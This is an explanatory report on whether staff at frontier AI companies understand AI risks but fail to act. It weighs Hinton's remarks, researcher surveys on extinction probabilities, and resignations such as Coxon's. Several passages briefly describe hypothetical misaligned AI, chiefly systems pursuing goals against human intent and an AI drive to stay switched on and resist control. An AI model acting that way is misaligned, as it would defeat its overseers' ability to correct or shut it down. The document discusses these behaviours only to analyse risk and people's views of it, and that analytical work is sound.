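# Do AI industry insiders understand the risks of AI but fail to act on them? The evidence

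## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Critics of the artificial intelligence industry often charge that the people who build the most capable AI systems know how dangerous those systems could become, but play the danger down or do too little about it. The charge concerns the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Insiders are these companies' current and former employees and executives. University AI researchers are a separate group, with different incentives and often different information. The best-known source of the charge is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 after about a decade there and won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks.

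### What Hinton said

Hinton made the remark in a podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (24 July 2025). Near the end, the host, Kate McCann, asked him what the companies know that the public does not. Hinton said he believed "a lot of the people in big companies, not all of them" understand the risks well. He gave the example of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who he thinks understands the risks and "really wants to do something about it". He added that he thinks many people in the big companies are "downplaying the risks publicly".

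Later versions of the claim were stronger. Business Insider changed "a lot" to "most" and said that those people understood the risks but did not act on them. The trade site Storyboard18 wrote in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* that corporate leaders were "actively avoiding meaningful action" and called Hassabis a "rare exception". Hinton had not called Hassabis a rare exception or claimed that insiders fail to act. He named only one insider in his answer, and he credited that person with wanting to act.

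Hinton also did not say whether the "many" who downplay the risks are among the "a lot" who understand them. It is natural to hear him as meaning the same people, but the two groups could overlap a lot or a little. Nor did he say which risks he meant. Earlier in the interview he had talked about unemployment, autonomous weapons, the manipulation of elections and AI wiping out humanity. Storyboard18 narrowed "the risks" to existential ones in its headline.

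Hinton's remark is an informed opinion. He named no one except Hassabis, cited no conversations or documents, and had left Google more than two years earlier. In the same answer, he rejected as a myth the story that he was an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth, which would have made him a witness to concealment. He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, and that his wish to speak freely affected only the exact timing. His boss had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked, though Hinton expected that he would have censored himself. Journalists still repeat the story he rejected, as Wood (2026) did more than a year later in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*.

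Hinton's diagnosis has also varied. In an interview that Fortune first published three weeks after the podcast and later updated (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*), he said that short-term profit drives the companies' owners and curiosity about the next problem drives the researchers. If they have never given the long run much thought, they are not hiding anything. By November 2026 his complaint was simply that "we're not putting nearly enough effort" into learning to share the planet with a superintelligent AI (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). That "we" includes governments and everybody else as well as the industry.

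### Which risks

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future away from humanity. Most accounts of how this could happen involve superintelligence and a failure of alignment. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton gives the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately clever system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in, but it might not care what they wanted. Hinton said that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they are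 given.

Other dangers are already here. Hinton told Rogelberg that bad actors misusing AI, for example to make fake videos or launch cyberattacks, are a very different risk from AI itself becoming a bad actor. Biased data, fraud and lost jobs are separate from both. People have disagreed about which of these risks deserves attention since Hinton began warning publicly. Fortune (2023) quoted a critic who complained that Hinton was skipping over nearer problems "to worry about something farther off".

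The distinction affects what a given study can prove. An engineer may know a great deal about bias in a hiring tool and have no view on extinction, or the reverse. If a workplace study finds that managers dismiss fairness problems that staff raise, that is decent evidence about how companies treat unwelcome concerns in general, but it isn't evidence that the staff or the managers believe AI could kill everybody. Yet people often cite research on one kind of risk to support claims about the other.

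People in the field use p(doom) informally for a person's estimated probability of an existential catastrophe, but the figure means little without a stated outcome and date. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, while Rogelberg gives it as the chance of that happening after the development of superintelligence. If superintelligence had an even chance of arriving in that period, the second reading would imply an overall chance of 5% to 10%, leaving aside other routes to extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, specified both an outcome and a period in a post that appears in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), where he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

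These figures are not based on any method. Hinton said in September 2026, as Wood reports, that experts estimate by instinct and that the honest range is well above 1% and well below 99%. A p(doom) is poor evidence of how worried a person ought to be, but it is good evidence of how worried they are, which is what matters for judging whether insiders act on their beliefs.

### Four questions inside one claim

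"Insiders understand the risks but fail to act" runs together several questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

1. Who is aware, and of which risk? Surveys and first-hand statements bear on this.
2. Do those people say in public what they believe? Answering that takes a comparison of private and public statements.
3. Do they have the power to act? A junior engineer, a chief scientist and a chief executive differ enormously here, and even the chief executive has investors and rivals.
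4. Does what they do fall short of what they should do?

The answers to these questions can differ for the same person. Hubinger is plainly aware of the risk and does not downplay it, having said on social media that the AI industry may kill everybody. But leading a research team does not by itself give Hubinger control over how fast Anthropic builds. On the question of action, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger was defending Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and who held that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The two share much the same fear but disagree about the fourth question.

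A more senior example is Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in a post quoted by Axios that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By September 2026, some of the most senior technical staff were not publicly downplaying the risks, so that charge could not be applied to all insiders, even if it was accurate in July 2025.

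It is harder to say how many other insiders the claim fits, because the people who speak publicly may not be typical of the whole group (selection effects). Staff who post warnings or resign publicly are probably more worried than colleagues who do neither. But fear of losing a job or a friendship may keep other worried staff quiet. Counting public statements can't show which effect is larger.

### Too little by what standard

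Under-action means doing less about a risk than a stated standard requires. Without a standard, saying that someone does "too little" only expresses disapproval. Three standards are in common use, and the same conduct can meet one but not another.

One standard is whether people's conduct is consistent with their own stated beliefs. Hinton argues this way in Constantin, saying that you would not get on a bus if you were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. By that reasoning, anyone who puts the chance of human extinction above 10% and keeps building AI seems to fail the standard. But resigning from a frontier company doesn't protect an engineer from the risk the way staying off the bus protects a passenger, so whether the engineer should resign, given that belief, depends on what they think resigning would achieve. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate but expects a less careful replacement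 could stay and be consistent. Applying this standard therefore requires knowing more about a person's beliefs than a single percentage.

The company's own promises are easier to check. Most of them are in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Others are made separately, as in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anyone can later ask whether the evaluators got that access. However, a company can pass such checks by promising little or by rewriting a promise before it falls due.

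The remaining standard is what an outside regulator would demand of another dangerous industry. According to Ma, Hinton told the Atlantic that members of Congress were receptive to a comparison between AI regulation and the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which requires evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale. He regards the companies' own calls to deliberately slow the advance of AI capabilities as better than nothing but not good enough, and wants the government to have independent evaluators. Amodei has made similar comparisons. The plan for embedded evaluators borrows from bank supervision, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees, and his earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens frontier models to airplanes, which have to pass technical tests. Because insiders make these comparisons themselves, it is hard to dismiss them as an outsider's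 misunderstanding of the technology.

It is also the most demanding and the vaguest of the three. Drug regulators have clinical trials, but no comparable test exists for whether people could keep control of a superintelligence. A regulator might therefore forbid the work altogether if it insisted on proof, or approve nearly all of it if it settled for today's evaluations.

### Rival explanations

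When an insider keeps working on AI, or a company keeps building it, despite a danger that others call grave, there are at least four possible explanations. Only one of them is the scandal that the popular version of Hinton's remark implies.

Insiders may understand the risks but conceal their resistance to regulation. The New York legislator Alex Bores claimed in Axios that technology companies have long told the public one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. Hinton had said much the same on the podcast, summing up the industry's attitude as "show us the regulation and we won't like it". On this account, companies express alarm publicly and resist regulation privately, which is nearly the opposite of downplaying the risks. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that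 governments do not yet require.

Insiders may understand the risks but be unable to act alone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in February 2026 that he believes each chief executive of the main AI companies "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because investors would fire them. Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* reports that some had said so publicly and some had told him privately. The private statements are hearsay from unnamed people who have an interest in looking reluctant. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell also thinks many of these executives ignore or gloss over the risks, so on his account an executive can be unable to act alone and also evade the issue.

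Insiders may believe that taking part lowers the risk. Amodei argues that abstaining would forgo the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, whereas a careful company that succeeds commercially can make rivals compete on safety, a "race to the top". A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and so rejects the comparison to a throw of dice with fixed odds. Hinton told Kennedy that it is good that Anthropic warns of the dangers, but he is not convinced by the argument for pressing on in case China gets there first.

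Some insiders may not believe in the risk. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is "not grounded on science", according to Constantin. Huang is an insider only in a loose sense, because Nvidia supplies the frontier companies and is not usually counted among them, but some insiders may well agree with him. If they are sincere, they are not hiding a belief in the risk or failing to act on a fear they have stated. They could still fall short of a company promise or a regulator's standard.

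Each explanation leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | What insiders would say | How they would treat a binding rule on all companies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing and concealing | More alarm in private than in public, or public alarm that their lobbying contradicts | Oppose it, or praise the idea and fight the text | Private and public statements that match, even when candour is costly |
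| Knowing but unable to act alone | They want a slowdown, and rivals or investors stand in the way | Support it and help to make it enforceable | Refusing cheap precautions, or fighting rules that bind rivals equally |
| Believing that taking part lowers the risk | Open warnings, with a case for staying at the frontier | Support rules that hold rivals to careful practice | Dropping costly precautions once competition tightens |
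| Not believing in the risk | Low estimates in private as well as in public | Oppose it as a needless burden | Internal messages that show serious worry |

That AI companies keep building does not by itself show which of the four explanations is right, because all four predict it. Critics often treat it as revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or value from what they do instead of what they say, and argue that insiders who were really afraid would stop. Conduct becomes informative where the explanations predict different things, above all when a rule or an agreement would bind every competitor at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes a statement by Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which is what somebody who felt unable to act alone would write.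 An employer who shared that view should welcome a workable rule when a legislature offers one. If it lobbies against the rule, the next step is to find out whether it objected to the drafting or to being bound at all.

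## Surveys of what AI researchers believe about the risks

Whether insiders understand the risks depends partly on what a large number of people believe, which surveys can measure. Several large surveys exist, but nearly all of them cover AI researchers in general, most of whom work at universities. They show how common a belief is in the field from which frontier companies hire, but are only weak evidence of what the companies' own staff think.

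### The 5% median

The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the October 2023 survey and was published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. The team contacted about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%.

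Respondents met the possibility of extinction twice. In one question, everybody had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions at random:

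| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The chance of the same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The chance of the same outcome from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

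Respondents gave a higher median probability to AI ending humanity through loss of control than to AI ending humanity in any way, although the first is only one case of the second and so can't be more likely. The gap is smaller than it looks. People answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents answering at least 10% rises only from 47% to 51%. Even so, the answers for the narrower event should have been lower. Respondents seem to have had a rough magnitude in mind, something like "unlikely, but not negligible", rather than a firm number.

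Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Stuart Russell has argued that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want, and 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. While 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, only 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Respondents who acknowledged a risk of extinction wanted more safety research much more often than they wanted a slowdown.

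The answers are now three years old, and opinion about timing can change fast. Between the 2022 and 2023 polls, respondents' forecast of when machines could outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2024 poll might show whether it stayed there. When a forum user, AlexChalk (2025), asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. They do not appear to have come out since.

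### The 3% who worry about it most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (2026) argue that asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe treats them as prophets and hides how varied their concerns are. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written AI papers on a preprint server, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

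The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of them, or about 126 people. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% depends on how the coders defined their categories. They had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). An answer expressing fear that people will lose control of superintelligence could have fit any of these. Together, the four categories cover at most about 10%, and probably less, since one answer could carry up to three codes. That is still a small minority, but about three times the headline figure.

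About half of the survey's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These group differences do not show that the same individuals hold both views, but clearly not everyone who thinks AGI is inevitable favours caution.

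### Why both results can be true

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% from their UCL survey as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. It does correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But it doesn't contradict the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey, which measures how likely researchers think extinction is, not whether it is their top worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI ends humanity at some unknown date, and who is certain that scammers are using it to fake voices today, may well name fraud when asked for one worry.

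The AI Impacts survey found the same pattern within one sample, so the UCL team's result is not simply due to surveying a less worried group. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals people had set wrongly ranked seventh for extreme concern.

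Anyone who weighs dangers by multiplying their probability by the number of people harmed should find that a 5% chance of extinction far outweighs nearly everything else on the list, since 5% of eight billion people is 400 million. Researchers who give that answer but worry more about misinformation may not weigh dangers this way, may care less about the distant future, or may not quite mean 5%. In any of these cases, it seems a stretch to say that they "understand the risks" in Hinton's sense, because they have accepted a number without drawing many conclusions from it. This fits his other diagnosis, that researchers are absorbed in the next problem and don't think much about the long run, better than the idea that they are hiding what they know.

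### How well researchers know the arguments

One small survey suggests that many AI researchers are unfamiliar with the arguments about AI risk, as we would expect if they have not thought the matter through. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (10%) responded. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a safety fellowship in Cambridge with which Field was affiliated.

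Field asked respondents how well they knew several terms from safety research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name, and 63% were equally unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence". According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of the latter term, which does not match the paper's table. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. It is central to the case that an AI could be dangerous even if nobody designed it to be hostile. Someone could know the idea without knowing the term, but anyone who has weighed the case for existential risk with any care would probably recognise the term.

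The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and resist control. Those who took the tool view knew less of the safety literature and wanted AGI sooner. Field infers that safety advocates should start by explaining their basic concepts. Field may be right, but the causation could as easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature than people who find the premise silly.

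Many of Field's respondents doubted the risks, which matters for the claim about insiders. Among respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, since one can think a danger is real but exaggerated, but the overlap is a reason to be careful about dividing researchers into those who know about the risks and those who don't.

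### Experts on risk

People who study AI risk for a living give much higher figures. In February 2026, people invited to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Some of the spread came from the wording. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

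The organisers said that the group was self-selected, and few people who think existential security is a waste of time would attend a summit on it. The poll is good evidence of what people in the safety community believe, but it is not simply a better-informed version of the AI Impacts result. The 59 people polled probably do know more than the AI Impacts respondents, but they probably also chose their careers because they were already worried.

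*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger panel. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk over the following five years. The study used the Delphi method over three rounds, in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The results need a different kind of caution because of how the panel was recruited. The team found experts through its own database, referrals, professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. It could calculate a response rate only for the database and referrals, where 163 of 826 people took part (20%).

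The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A wave of cybercrime could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these figures are not comparable with p(doom) estimates.

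The panel gave developers of general-purpose AI, alongside governments and regulators, high or primary responsibility for dealing with almost every risk. It also ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their peers, and that each expert rated only the risks in their own specialism, where they may be most concerned.

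### Percentages and "1 in X"

All the extinction estimates so far are percentages, and there is some reason to think that this format inflates them. The evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran a tournament on existential risks for specialists in the subject and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

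The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute showed them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

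The people whose answers fell so sharply in this result were college graduates. Neither the superforecasters nor the AI specialists took the "1 in X" version, though critics of p(doom) figures often cite the result as if it concerned experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought that the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views. That is a reasonable guess about people who enter a tournament on existential risk, but the typical author of a machine learning paper may have no considered view, so the format could affect their answers more.

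In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant something minuscule. She also says nobody has shown which format yields better answers. The lightning example could have lowered people's estimates, just as the percentage scale could have raised them.

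Her arguments make it unlikely that a researcher who answers 5% privately believes the chance is one in a million. They don't rule out that many researchers had no estimate until someone asked for one, and that a different question would have produced a different number. AI Impacts varies its questions to check for wording effects, but the variants in the table above change the event and keep the percentage scale, so they don't test whether the scale affects the answers.

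Wording strongly affected AI researchers' answers elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

### Who answers, and who declines

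Critics of the survey object to its premises as well as its numbers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risks. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it might happen.

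Dietterich is right about the assumption in the question on overall outcomes, but the three direct questions about extinction do not contain it, and their medians were no lower. His complaint about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely accepts it. She writes that respondents' predictions are often inconsistent and that nobody should treat them as reliable forecasts. She argues that the survey can still refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the results support that.

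Survey data only partly support the popular claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance that AI will kill everybody. Sundin complains in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that public figures such as the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari have repeated it, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has published a fact-check of it. In the 2022 poll, only 162 people answered the direct question for which the median answer was 10%. The larger 2023 sample supports "about half" better, since the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the question. But the words "kill everybody" are wrong, because the questions also covered permanent disempowerment. Grace concedes that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

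Researchers who are alarmed about AI may also be more likely to answer surveys than those who are not. Dietterich's refusal shows how this could happen. AI Impacts has tried harder than most to prevent it. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, guessed that junior researchers would be overrepresented because they get less email, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates. Mitchell also objected that the team had left out conferences devoted to AI and ethics, and the survey does miss those researchers.

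Critics also object that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please its funders. She criticises the UCL survey for its lower response rate, for reporting no attempt to measure who had not responded, and for excluding a fifth of completed responses. Both teams have a stake in the argument, but AI Impacts has the better case on response bias.

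The AI Impacts survey's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as the overall median. As AI Impacts argues, the result therefore can't be explained by campaigners flocking to the survey. But if people who have thought little about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer is weak evidence that anybody has understood the danger.

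An earlier survey gives some idea of how much the results might depend on who runs the survey and when. In 2019, a different team asked researchers who had published at two of the same conferences nearly the same question about long-run outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of 2,652 took part and that the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. At either 2% or 5%, the typical AI researcher considers catastrophe possible but unlikely.

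### The missing survey of company staff

No representative survey of staff at frontier AI companies appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from the minority of respondents in broader surveys who work in industry, but "industry" there can mean any business that employs AI researchers, from a bank to a start-up.

Industry researchers' views look much like those of academics. In the AI Impacts data, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was at least 5%, as it was for the other groups the team checked. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% of respondents in both industry and academia in the UCL data worried most about existential risk. Its author, Karanam, did most of the coding. The UCL team did find that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI.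 Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but there were only about 18 of them. Nine of the Delphi study's 272 experts came from frontier companies, but the team does not report their views separately.

If frontier company staff resembled industry researchers in general, most of them would acknowledge a small chance of catastrophe but worry more about other things. That would fit inattention or disbelief better than concealment, since respondents had little to gain by playing down the risks to a university survey team. But there are good reasons to doubt that frontier staff resemble other industry researchers. They see systems before the public does. Some joined because they were already worried about AI, while other people who were just as worried must have refused to apply. Those who stay often hold shares whose value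 depends on the technology doing well. Some of these influences would make frontier staff more worried than other researchers and some less, and nobody has measured their combined effect.

Outsiders would find it difficult to survey what AI company employees believe. AI Impacts built its mailing list from published papers, but many company employees publish nothing, and only their employers have a full list of names. The companies could commission an independent, anonymous survey. Respondents would need to give the probability of a stated outcome by a stated date, and to say whether they feel free to give the same answer in public. More than three quarters of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked in universities, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' views to become harder to hear as the work moves into companies with an interest in secrecy.

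So far, the only estimates from inside the companies come from people who volunteered them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade and an estimate of up to 20% from Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI. Both are well above the median researcher's 5%, and Hubinger's covers a far shorter period.

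## Resignations, staff statements and open letters

Since nobody has surveyed the staff of frontier companies, most of what outsiders know about their views comes from people who resigned publicly, posted under their own names or signed open letters. Unlike most survey respondents, these people have seen the companies from the inside. But most of their colleagues have not spoken publicly, so their views may not be typical.

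### From the 2023 statement to Jan Leike

In May 2023, the heads of three frontier AI companies signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence statement, which Hinton also signed. It is therefore hard to argue that these executives have hidden the danger altogether, though they could still have played it down afterwards. The statement is much weaker evidence about whether they acted on the danger, because the signatories did not call for any law or commit their companies to anything.

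A year later, in May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from one of those companies, OpenAI, where he had helped to lead the team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. In a post that Fortune (2026) compares with later resignations, he wrote that safety culture and processes at OpenAI "have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The American Bazaar, he had also disagreed with its leaders about the company's "core priorities" for some time. If so, the leaders had heard his concern and decided against it, or at least had not satisfied him. Leike went on to lead safety research at Anthropic, so he evidently objected to how OpenAI was building frontier AI, not to building it at all.

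### Jacob Coxon's two diagnoses

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Unlike Leike, who had worked on safety, Coxon had worked on making models more capable. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". "Self-improving" refers to AI that does the research needed to build its successors.

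Coxon thought OpenAI and Anthropic were going wrong in different ways. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else would act responsibly.

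Only Coxon's account of Anthropic fits the popular claim that insiders understand the risks and fail to act. If he is right about OpenAI, the problem there is closer to inattention, the other explanation Hinton gave. Even at Anthropic, Coxon describes people who keep building AI because they think a less careful company would otherwise build it first. Their reasoning could be badly mistaken without anyone hiding anything.

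He did accuse some insiders of playing the danger down. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while the same people "express fear privately". This is close to what Hinton said about downplaying, and Coxon had recently worked at two of the companies. But he named no executives, quoted no conversations and did not say which company he meant. His description could fit executives who mislead people by calling a catastrophe remote in public while expecting one in private, but it could also fit executives who give journalists their private estimate in politer words, which is not misleading.

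His evidence about conduct is weaker than the posts suggest. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop* the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

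Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, suggests why Coxon could call the company irresponsible without having seen it cut corners. On this reading, Coxon did not call the safety work fake, but he thought it was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes two later posts that fit this reading. Coxon wrote that the final stage "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He was therefore judging Anthropic roughly as an outside regulator would, so his testimony is little evidence of whether it keeps its own promises.

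Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares is decent evidence that he believes what he wrote, but not that he is right. He still holds equity in OpenAI, though accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be unlikely to raise its value.

Critics claimed that he had been at Anthropic for only six weeks. He had been there for four months, which is still short, and since he spent most of the three years at OpenAI, he is probably a better witness to its culture than to Anthropic's. Critics also pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive 18 minutes before his first post. As paddo notes, this suggests that he arranged the publicity in advance, as people with a message usually do, but that doesn't affect whether the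 message is true.

Statements by two senior people at OpenAI complicate Coxon's account of the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cautioned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence unless alignment became more robust before they built it, according to Axios. Both clearly understand the stakes, but Coxon was describing the staff at large, and their views are weak evidence about several thousand employees.

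### What serving colleagues confirmed

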